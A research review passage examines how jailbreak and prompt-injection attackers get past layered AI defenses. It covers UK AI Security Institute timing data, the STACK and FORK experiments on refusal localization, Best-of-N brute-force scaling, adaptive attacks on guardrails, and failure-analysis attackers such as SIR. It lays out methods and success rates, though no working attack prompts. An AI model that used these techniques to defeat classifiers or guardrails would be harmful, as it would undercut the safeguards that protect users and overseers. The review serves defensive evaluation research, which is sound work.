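The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system the institute has tested. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that they took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute's widely repeated figure of a 40-fold increase comes from this comparison.

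The kind of harm mattered almost as much. On a single model, the testers needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and special training. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack.

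Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the ten-minute figure shows why. The testers broke that model with a public attack they already knew, so the figure includes hardly any searching. In the seven-hour case, they had to find something new. The 40-fold increase therefore partly reflects that known attacks were no longer enough, which is an important change but doesn't mean that a layer became 40 times as strong.

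The institute's testers have also had far more information than an ordinary attacker. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them its internal policies, its safety monitors' reasoning, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately, which makes it almost automatic to identify the layer that blocked an attack.

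Knowing which layer blocked an attack may not fully explain why the institute succeeds where bounty hunters usually fail. Its testers are also specialists who have worked on these problems for years, and they have better tools. Since February 2026, these have included the institute's own automated attack, which works against the best-defended systems. The four outside firms that tested GPT-6 Astra knew which layer had blocked them, but that wasn't enough for them to succeed.

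### What the 2026 system cards add

The institute's more recent results suggest that some attacks still took only hours to find in mid-2026. According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card by the cybersecurity site Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked over long tasks and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar methods.

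In December 2026 the institute published a test of newer models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. It ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled to measure their capabilities, so the results don't show how long a jailbreak would take.

OpenAI reports that its own searches found new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra that produced help with developing cyberattacks. The company then added protections against them. One measured part of the automated testing used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI had reported more than 700,000 such hours for the GPT-5.6 models, but the two figures aren't comparable because the Astra figure is only a partial count. OpenAI gives no hours for the outside firms, so it is hard to know how much their failure to find a jailbreak should reassure anyone.

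The Astra card does report a test of one layer alone, the model's refusal training. With no classifiers running, Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological risks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. Sol's low score was expected, because OpenAI had told its attacking programs to write prompts that beat earlier models. The result is good evidence that old attacks no longer work against Astra's refusal training, but it doesn't show how long a person would need to find a new attack.

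Testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also have to check which model wrote each answer. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. As a result, Anthropic reports, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. After a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of them and that the rest contained only general public information, Kovacs reported for the news site SecurityWeek. The report doesn't explain how the mix-up happened, but when a system switches models, testers can easily mistake a successful block for a successful jailbreak. A test that measures the time to a jailbreak would include the same error if it stopped the clock at the first harmful-looking answer.

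Disputes like this are one reason to grade jailbreaks by what they get from the model. Anthropic has begun to draft a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale could eventually make hours from different tests easier to compare.

### What an hour measures

Finding a jailbreak involves a lot of luck. If an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute, the time to the first success varies widely, and a single result of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. If two defenses were equally strong, a rise as large as the institute's, from ten minutes to seven hours, would occur only about 2% of the time, so that 40-fold rise probably isn't just luck. A tenfold gap, like the one between different companies' models, would occur about 9% of the time.

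Times to success, like the prompt counts of Gandalf's winners, leave out everyone who failed. The participant who found the high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final version took 30 hours, while all the participants together spent 1,736 hours, almost 60 times as long.

Neither figure shows how skill was distributed. Suppose 100 people each attack a defense for 20 hours. In one case, each person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success per hour. In another, 99 have no chance and one expert has a 1 in 20 chance per hour. On average, both groups will find about one jailbreak in 2,000 total hours. But someone from the first group working alone would need about a year of full-time work to find one, while the expert would need about 20 hours. The public demonstration, in which four of 339 people finished, looks more like the second case. The published totals don't show whether 13 people or two found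 the older design's 13 high-risk vulnerabilities.

Incentives also affect how many hours an attack takes. Sharma and colleagues point out that their participants were paid once they reached half the detail of an unrestricted answer, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. A criminal might value the result at far more than $35,000, or might give up after an afternoon and try another company's model. Experts also get more done in an hour each year as they learn and their tools improve, so if the institute still needs seven hours for a model in 2027, the defense may have become considerably stronger.

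Davies gives only total times, and for the question of diagnosis the most important missing detail is how the hours divide among the layers. Suppose a seven-hour total consists of half an hour on the model's refusals, half an hour on the input classifier and six hours on the output classifier. Doubling the time needed for the first would raise the total to only seven and a half hours, while doubling it for the last would raise it to 13. An even split would call for different priorities. It would also help to know how long the testers spent finding out which layer had refused, since a refusal label could save that time. The institute's testers were in an unusually good position to record these details because they could have safeguards switched off one by one.

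## Experiments that vary what the attacker learns from a refusal

Researchers who build their own layered defense can control what an attacker learns from each refusal. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) did this in *STACK*, using a defense built from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The team came mainly from FAR.AI, a research organization, and the UK AI Security Institute, which also funded the work.

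### Six kinds of access

McKenzie and colleagues sort attackers by two criteria, one of which is how much access the attacker has to individual layers. With separable access, an attacker can send text to any layer individually. With semi-separable access, every request has to go through the whole stack, but the attacker can tell which layer refused. With inseparable access, the attacker learns only that the stack refused.

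The other is how much of a layer's workings the attacker sees. A black-box attacker sees only whether a classifier accepted or refused a text, and what the model wrote. A white-box attacker also sees the scores behind those decisions and can calculate how a change to the text would affect them.

This gives six combinations. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, McKenzie and colleagues note which ones they consider realistic:

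| | Separable | Semi-separable | Inseparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Separate access to each layer, without scores | The best current defenses, such as Anthropic's classifiers | Extremely restrictive, probably unrealistic |
| White-box | Open-weight stacks, including stand-ins for practice | Not realistic | Not realistic |

Separable access can be useful to an attacker, even though someone who can query a model directly has no need to get past its classifiers. The attacker may have this access to a similar system and practice there. Some companies also offer their classifiers as separate services.

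The second and third columns differ in localization, which means knowing which layer blocked a request. A semi-separable attacker can tell this from the refusal itself, either from a label or from indirect signs such as how long the refusal took. When the team tested two commercial models in 2025, Anthropic's software interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which layer had blocked a request, and the team could infer the layer for OpenAI's GPT-5 over successive requests.

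### The stack and the requests

McKenzie and colleagues placed Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, between two classifiers. The input classifier read each request, and the output classifier read the finished answer without seeing the request. The researchers tried six open-weight models as classifiers. The best was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model given instructions and two examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a version of Gemma 2 that its developer had trained specifically to detect harmful text.

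The experiments used two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects from illegal goods to disinformation, and some of them could have an innocent purpose. ClearHarm's requests are about causing harm with weapons and have no plausible legitimate use. A language model graded the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got top marks for being both convincing and specific.

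A classifier can look very strong if it refuses nearly everything, so the team adjusted each stack to refuse about 15% of a sample of 4,000 harmless requests. This makes the classifiers comparable, but it also favors the defender, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because 15% is far too high for most products. (The sample did include harmless requests of a kind that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.)

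### 0%, 71% and 33%

On ClearHarm, conventional automated attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the Gemma 2 stack, compared with 71% for an attacker who knew which layer had refused and 33% for one who practiced on a stand-in system.

The classifiers account for the 0%. Against the bare model, the same three conventional attacks succeeded on between 62% and 100% of ClearHarm requests. On StrongREJECT, the best of them still got through the full stack 12% of the time, perhaps because ambiguous requests are easier to make look innocent.

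The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of stack. With the five other classifiers, the best conventional attack succeeded on 9%, 13%, 77%, 84% and 100% of ClearHarm requests. In the last case, localization could not have raised the success rate. The gap also depends on the 15% calibration. With a more realistic setting, some conventional attacks would probably have got through the Gemma 2 stack too, which would have narrowed the gap.

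The 71% also comes from one favorable combination of model and requests. When the team switched to three other models and to the StrongREJECT requests, the attacker who knew which layer had refused succeeded less often in some cases, but always more than 30% of the time.

The experimental output classifier waited for the complete answer, whereas Anthropic's deployed classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues say their stand-in attack would be ineffective against that kind of classifier, so the 33% probably doesn't apply to the best commercial systems.

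### What else differed between the attackers

The experiment compares conventional attackers, who ignore refusals, with one who is told which layer refused and learns from it. The conventional attackers couldn't have used that information, because their programs generated each rewording independently of earlier results. The jump from 0% to 71% therefore doesn't isolate the value of knowing which layer refused. Measuring that would require an attacker who learns from refusals without being told which layer they came from, and the experiment doesn't include one.

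The attacks also differed in the number of techniques they used. The best conventional attack relied on a method of persuading the model that wasn't designed to get past a classifier. The attacker who scored 71% used the same method on the model and a second one on the classifiers. Some of the improvement must therefore come from having a technique for every layer.

The attacks also differed in effort. The conventional attacks made between 40 and 1,000 attempts per request. Developing the 71% attack took 507 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $1,000, excluding the considerable computing used to find good settings. Its reported settings imply roughly five million queries to the input classifier alone, so a provider with any traffic-level monitoring would have had ample opportunity to detect it.

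This attacker also did very little diagnosis in the full sense. The label showed which layer had refused, and a program then tried variations and kept those that passed more often, without determining why. Much like the attack on router PINs, this one used localization between layers and brute force within each one.

The stand-in attacker makes the comparison even harder. Developing this attack took only 15 chip-hours, or about $30, and using it took 40 attempts per harmful request on the real target. Practicing on a stand-in gave the attacker the classifiers' scores, which are more informative than a label. To save time, the researchers also picked the most promising solutions by trying them on individual layers of the target. They say that testing pairs of solutions against the whole stack would also have worked in theory, but they didn't do that, so 33% is not the success rate of an attacker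 who can't tell which layer caused a refusal.

The 38-point difference between the two therefore doesn't measure the effect of localization either. The attacker with labels had more than 30 times as much computing power, which makes labels look more useful than they are. The stand-in attacker had scores and some help from the target's individual layers, which has the opposite effect. These results don't show which bias is larger.

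The 33% result makes it less likely that labels from the target are essential during the search. If they were, an attacker who did nearly all the work on a different system should have had almost no success. A good part of the gain seems to come from working on the layers one at a time, whether on the target or on a stand-in. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look the same whichever layer produced them. This would stop their own labeled method, but not necessarily an attacker with a good stand-in.

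Their tests of commercial models suggest that labels aren't always enough. Against Claude Opus 4, the automated search failed on its own because the input classifier blocked everything, which left the program with no better or worse attempts to choose between. It became useful only after people had found a partial weakness by hand. This is only one episode, but it is a case where human judgment supplied something that neither labels nor computing power could. (The team had Anthropic's permission, and says that the volume of harmful requests would otherwise have got its account banned. It eventually obtained harmful answers from both Opus 4 and GPT-5, and the developers fixed some of the weaknesses.)

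### What composition cost the attacker

The experiment is more convincing on composition, because the team ran the combined attack with and without the classifiers. Without them, it did worse than the conventional attack it was partly based on. McKenzie and colleagues attributed this to interference. They had worked out how to get past each layer separately, and the methods that got an answer past the output classifier sometimes made it less helpful or relevant.

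The conventional attack got harmful answers to 99% of ClearHarm requests from the bare model. The combined attack must have scored between 71% and 99% against that model, since the classifiers can only remove harmful answers.

The success rate per try probably fell by a larger proportion than the overall rate, because both attacks had 40 tries at each request. If every request were equally hard and every try independent, a 99% success rate would mean that about 11% of tries worked, and a 71% rate would mean about 3%. On those assumptions, composing the solutions and then facing the classifiers cut the success rate per try by nearly three quarters. This is a rough estimate, since the real requests surely varied in difficulty.

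In the theory section's terms, this corresponds to a chance *s* of about 0.28 that a combination works. At that value, the layer-by-layer attacker in the invented three-layer example would need about 575 attempts on average, compared with 50,000 for brute force. Composition was evidently an obstacle in this stack, but far too small to cancel the layer-by-layer attacker's advantage.

The team also ran four combinations from start to finish and reported the best one, at 71%, as its main result. Every part had worked well against its own layer, but the combinations differed noticeably in how well their parts worked together. An attacker can keep the best combination, so 71% is a reasonable figure for a developer to worry about, though it overestimates what a typical combination achieves.

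### Changing only the message

A more direct test would keep the attacker and the defense the same and change only what a refusal reveals. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. In its experiments, a single language model serves as the guardrail and checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as changing a regular payment. Another language model, the attacker, tries to steer the agent into harmful actions that its user didn't request.

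One version of the guardrail answered every forbidden action with the same fixed message, while the other explained the problem. When the attacker could read the messages and adapt, it succeeded in 30.3% of scenarios with the fixed message and 39.3% with explanations. With 474 scenarios, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Some of the gap may not come from what the attacker learned. In a second set of tests, the attacks were fixed in advance and the attacker never saw a message, but success still rose from 1.2% to 2.7%. The agent also reads the explanations and may act differently because of them. The guardrail's decisions could also shift slightly when it has to write an explanation. The 1.5-point rise is small next to the nine-point gap, but it more than doubles the success rate, and the two sets of tests differ too much in difficulty to simply subtract one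 rise from the other.

More detail doesn't always help the attacker. Man and colleagues also trained the guardrail's decisions and explanations against an attacker who read every message. With the trained decisions, the attack success rate was 22.6% when the guardrail returned a fixed message and 22.1% when it returned the trained explanations. An explanation apparently helps only when it contains something the attacker can act on.

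These results concern the reason for a refusal and come from a single guardrail, so they can't show how much an attacker gains by knowing which of several layers refused. *Proteus* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar comparison with an automated attacker, which succeeded in four of five cases when it received detailed findings and three of five when it received only a verdict. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the same attacker against the same layered defense with and without refusal labels.

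### What an unlabeled refusal gives away

Such an experiment would need refusals that really are indistinguishable, and these may be hard to produce. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, tested whether an outsider can tell a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal without knowing anything about the system in advance. Their method uses features of the response such as its format, wording and timing. It distinguished the two with an average F1 score of 98%. (F1 combines the share of real blocks that the method catches with the share of its reported blocks that are real.)

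*Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary from the security company Mindgard, covers tests of 162 configurations, which combined nine guardrails, six ways of presenting a block and three models. Forty prompts were enough to detect that a guardrail was present in every configuration. A language model that only read the replies detected 86% of the guardrails, and it wrongly reported one in a third of the control tests, which had none. People who judge a refusal by its wording may make similar mistakes.

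This is localization with only two possible answers, the model or the guardrail. An attacker facing both an input and an output classifier would still need to tell those apart. Hackett and Garraghan argue that the source of a refusal matters for choosing techniques, but a high score at telling refusals apart does not measure how many more attacks succeed.

How much even a perfect label would add depends on how refusals are divided between the layers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted which refusals came from a guardrail and which from the model behind it. When the guardrail read disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals, so a label would give the attacker almost one bit of information per refusal. When the harmful request arrived in a form that the guardrail couldn't read, the model produced every refusal, and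 the attacker would have learned nothing new from a label after the first few.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer can get this count easily. The guardrail's fixed message replaces the model's answer, so the developer only has to search stored responses for that message. An outsider has to infer the count from indirect signs.

Refusals alone have also been enough to identify known open-weight guardrails. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 22 systems for four of these guardrails, used as input classifiers, and were right every time. An attacker who can do this can practice on a copy of the actual classifier instead of an approximate stand-in. But the method requires a copy of the guardrail being tested for, so it can't identify a classifier that a company has built from scratch and kept private.

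## Experiments that vary how automated attackers search

A program can send thousands of versions of a request in the time a person takes to think about the first refusal. Brute force is therefore a much stronger alternative to diagnosis for automated attackers than for human ones.

### Ten thousand tries at one request

In the best-known demonstration of pure brute force, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random surface changes to a harmful request and sent up to 10,000 versions of it, stopping when one got a harmful answer.

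The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and checked by hand the answers that their automatic grader flagged as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 0.6% of the time when each request was sent once, unchanged. With 10,000 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests for that model, 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of attempts *N* roughly according to a power law, −ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b). Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit it closely:

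| Attempts per request | Attack success rate | −ln(success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.2% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | 0.25 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves the number in the last column. If that continued, the attack would succeed on about 88% of requests after 100,000 attempts and 93% after a million. Reaching 99% would take about a billion attempts per request.

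The success rate rose from 41% after 100 attempts to only 63% after 1,000. If every attempt on every request had the same chance of working, it would have passed 99%. It rose more slowly because the requests vary enormously in difficulty. Random changes soon succeed on the easy requests, so most of the attempts are made on the harder ones.

The curve is useful for short-range forecasts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text requests. Longer forecasts are riskier. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, and argues that the faster growth others have reported at large *N* could come from small test sets. With 159 requests, a 99% success rate would leave only one or two unbroken, too few to show the curve's shape.

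The attackers also learned very little from their successes. A text request that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and the models they asked couldn't tell successful versions from failed ones. Trying to work out why one version had succeeded would mostly have wasted a tester's time.

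Combining random changes with an existing jailbreak technique greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random changes alone took about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate. Adding the technique cut this to 274, even though the technique alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests.

### Random search against several layers

Most of these tests measured a single layer, the model's own refusal training. Gemini had an optional safety filter, which Hughes and colleagues switched off because an attacker would do the same. They couldn't do this with Cygnet, a Gray Swan system with undisclosed defenses. Their brute-force attack got past those defenses on 67% of requests, but only after a little human diagnosis, in which they guessed that Gray Swan might be using classifiers and adjusted the model's system prompt.

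The power law gives a rough estimate of how a classifier would affect this kind of attack. Suppose the classifier lets through a random 1 in 100 of the altered requests. Then 10,000 attempts would succeed about as often as 100 attempts without the classifier, and the success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from 78% to about 41%. Reaching 78% again would take a million attempts per request. If the classifier recognizes a request however the attacker alters its surface form, no number of attempts is enough. This may partly explain why conventional attacks scored 0% against McKenzie and colleagues' best stack.

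Weaker classifiers reduce attack success less. *Red-TTT* (2026) tested three of them as input classifiers in front of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. One attacker, a fixed language model that kept its best result from many attempts, had a success rate of 64.5% with no classifier and between 45.5% and 50.5% with one. A second attacker, which updated itself during the attack, dropped from 77.5% to between 59% and 63%.

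The attacker that learned was thus about 13 percentage points ahead with or without the classifier. The theory of layered search suggests that learning should matter more with two layers. The scoring may explain why it didn't. When the classifier blocked a request, the attacker got an empty response, which could have served as a refusal label. But that response counted as a failure in the score, so the attacker had little reason to treat the two layers differently.

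Large numbers of attempts can also be misleading. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-*N* result is informative only if the attempts differ. If neither the request nor the system's behavior varies, 10,000 attempts reveal no more than one. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct answers the attempts produced. That count would also be a sensible check on any claim that a defense has withstood a given number of attacks.

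Automated searches other than random sampling can also run on very little information. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a search that learned only whether the classifier had flagged each input got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, while random sampling failed even against basic ones. The method took months to develop and needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The institute ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been banned before the search finished.

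The search also dealt with only one layer. An existing jailbreak, found by people, got past the model's refusals, so the institute's researchers had divided the problem into layers before the program started. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper about the method, each query gave the program one bit of information. Removing detail from refusals may therefore stop some automated attackers without stopping the best ones.

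### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defense by running a collection of known attacks against it, which is the most rigid form of technique-cycling. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defenses with methods that adapt to the defense. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

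Eight of the defenses protect AI agents from prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. For these, Nasr and colleagues compared one fixed attack template with an automated search on a set of 80 scenarios. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario. It asked a language model to improve on earlier attempts, and showed it the system's responses along with a score from 1 to 10. These are some of the results:

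| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (a classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (a classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

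The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so that test alone would give every defense a perfect score without showing whether any of them worked. PIGuard cut the search's success rate from 75% to 49%, a drop too large to be luck, while PromptGuard made no difference.

PIGuard's protection had a price, however. The share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed fell from 72% to 54%.

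Defenses that do better on fixed data don't necessarily do better against adaptive attackers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed more accurate probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google deployed. But they report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

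Nasr and colleagues call any attack that adjusts to the defense adaptive, including programs that only follow a score, so an adaptive attack need not involve diagnosis. Their experiment with the MELON defense comes closer to testing whether understanding helps. With Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the search had no information about how the defense worked, and in 95% when the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and its implementation.

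Knowing why attacks fail helped substantially. But the attacker was given the explanation and did not have to infer it from refusals, which is the difficult part of diagnosis. The uninformed search also achieved most of the same success, apparently by finding working attacks by chance.

The study provides less evidence about combining defenses, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defense in isolation. They do say that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several guardrails. It would be useful to know how many more queries those attacks needed.

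### People against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of 29 scenarios, the participants and the search program attacked the same combination of model and defense. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favors the humans. Hundreds of people could attack a scenario, each starting afresh, while the program had a single run. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed about 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some scenarios are harder than others, but a good part of the humans' lead could come from having more separate starts.

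Individuals did about as well as the program. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two participants did worse than the program. The program also gave every scenario the same budget, while people could put more effort into some than others.

The participants didn't know which defenses were active, if any, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. That gave them far more information for diagnosis than a chatbot user gets from a refusal. The results don't show how much they used it.

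Counting successes per submission doesn't help much either. On one challenge, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The higher rate probably came from people who had practiced on other challenges, or who kept resubmitting shorter versions of an attack that worked because the contest rewarded short ones. The classifier is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack.

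### Manual and automated players

Automation seems to do better in a larger set of records. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The data span 400 days on Crucible, a public site where people try to make AI systems reveal secrets or break other rules. They treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation, and 47.6% of those in which they worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, although many of these had only a few automated users.

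People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used automation. The paper's headline figure is that manual solutions were 5.2 times as fast, though these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading too much into the difference in speed, because someone who can solve a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program.

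The definition of automation causes a more serious problem. To train their method for telling the two groups apart, the researchers labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual. The number of requests was then the strongest indicator that a session was automated. A player who quit after five messages was therefore very likely to count as manual, so some of the gap between the groups comes from how long people persisted.

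Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, almost 60 times the manual average of 8. Automated users still failed in three cases out of ten. If every attempt were equally likely to work, a 47.6% chance of success across eight attempts would imply near certainty after 472. The extra attempts probably went mostly into challenges that were hard to begin with, as with Hughes and colleagues' requests.

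Both manual and automated attacks can involve diagnosis or brute force. Mulla and colleagues observed that many of the programs adjusted their approach according to the system's responses. Some users studied the results of one automated run before starting another. A person typing messages by hand may just be going through a list.

Users who combined manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it in 63.1% of cases, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. The lower rate is not good evidence against involving people, because someone who turns to a program after failing by hand is usually facing a hard challenge. Mulla and colleagues recommend a combination in which people find a promising approach and programs explore variations on it. McKenzie and colleagues ended up working this way against Claude Opus 4.

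### Stronger attackers and different instructions

If diagnosis takes intelligence, more capable attackers should do better. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that the models would cooperate as attackers, then had them use four existing attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects.

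An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Against any one target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. The typical relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the two models have equal scores, the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 80% should succeed about 71% of the time against a target that scores 60%. If they swap roles, the figure falls to about 8%.

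These numbers describe typical targets, but four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavier safety training. The researchers also didn't examine layered defenses, so their results can't show whether capable attackers are especially good at dealing with several safeguards at once.

A more capable attacker might write more persuasive requests, know more techniques, or draw better conclusions from refusals. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a hint that persuasion matters, but the evidence is only suggestive because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them.

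They also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. Their calculation represents a person by a fixed test score of 89.8%, but red-teamers learn from one attack to the next and increasingly use AI tools. The UK AI Security Institute's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks within hours in mid-2026. The forecast may be more informative about people who work without AI tools.

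The same attacker can also do better or worse depending on how its instructions are worded. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks, which succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. Short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) did better than medium ones (14.9%). The general patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a frontier model as the attacker and as the target.

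Naming a more specific harm sometimes lowered the success rate. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the open-weight targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a particular severe harm. The more specific instructions apparently led to requests that the model recognized more easily.

The evidence about examples is weaker than one might expect from the number of attacks. All the instructions came from five original texts, and whether an instruction contained examples depended on which text it came from. Some other feature of those texts could explain the results.

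Even so, these results complicate comparisons between attackers that diagnose and attackers that don't. Researchers usually make a language model diagnose by telling it to, which makes its instructions longer and often adds examples. Those changes alone could produce an improvement of several percentage points, even if the model learned nothing from refusals.

### Do any of these programs diagnose?

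A program that diagnoses, unlike one that only follows a score, has a hypothesis about what happened that predicts certain results and not others. If the hypothesis is that the output classifier blocked an answer because of its content, the program should predict that a harmless question on the same subject will get through. If the system refuses that question too, the program should revise the hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't have to be in words, but it must be possible for it to be wrong.

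Hughes and colleagues' random changes involve no such belief. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more sophisticated attacker that trains against a defending model. On jailbreak attempts, its reward rises as the defending model's answer gets closer to the most harmful one possible. The attacker may learn a lot about how defenses behave, but its reward doesn't depend on knowing which layer refused.

A higher score can also be misleading. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker raised its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, which provided no meaningful evidence about the defense. An attacker with a belief about the defense can also be mistaken, but a tester can check that belief.

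Nasr and colleagues' search program is harder to classify. They argue that a plain yes-or-no score would turn the problem "into a random search", so they also gave the attacking model the target's responses. A capable model could use these to work out what had gone wrong, or it could just produce another plausible variation, and the success rates don't show which happened.

Changes in an attacker's results over time don't show whether it is diagnosing a defense or using brute force. Against one defense, an attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained with scores did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack on specific details of the mechanism. A program following a score can improve this suddenly without any insight, once it has one partial success to build on. The attacker had also read the section of the defense's paper that explained the mechanism,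 so it may have learned those details there rather than from its attempts.

Panfilov and colleagues found some evidence that simple attackers make little use of feedback. They kept the attacking model the same and changed the model that judged its attempts. Stronger judges were better at picking out the most promising attempt, but the attacker's best result from 25 attempts hardly changed. More accurate feedback evidently didn't lead it to write better attacks. They tested only two attackers, both small by current standards, so stronger models may well learn more from feedback.

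The most relevant experiment is in *SIR*, where Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They planted instructions in a forum comment that the agent would read. After each failure, a second model examined the record, identified the behavior that had stopped the attack, such as distrust of the source, and proposed a new strategy. The program added these strategies to a shared library for later attempts.

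Xiong and colleagues compared an attacker that analyzes failures with the same attacker without that analysis. Both versions had up to ten attempts at each of 50 cases, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed its user's task.

| Target | Without failure analysis | With failure analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% |

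In total, the attacker succeeded in 53 of 150 cases with the analysis and 26 without it. This is much better evidence than the contests provide, because the attacking model, the targets and the number of attempts were the same in both conditions. It suggests that studying failures can roughly double an automated attacker's success rate.

The experiment doesn't show that the diagnoses were right, however. The attacker with failure analysis also had more strategies to draw on. A model that invented new strategies without seeing any failures might have produced some of the same improvement, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. The program also saw much more than a refusal message, including the agent's actions and any reasoning the system returned.

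A further test suggests that the strategies themselves were valuable. Xiong and colleagues froze the library and used it on 50 new cases, with one attempt at each and no further analysis. Success rose from 28% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 6% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These gains are nearly as large as those from analyzing failures during the attack. An attacker may therefore be able to use techniques from another attacker's diagnosis without understanding why they work.

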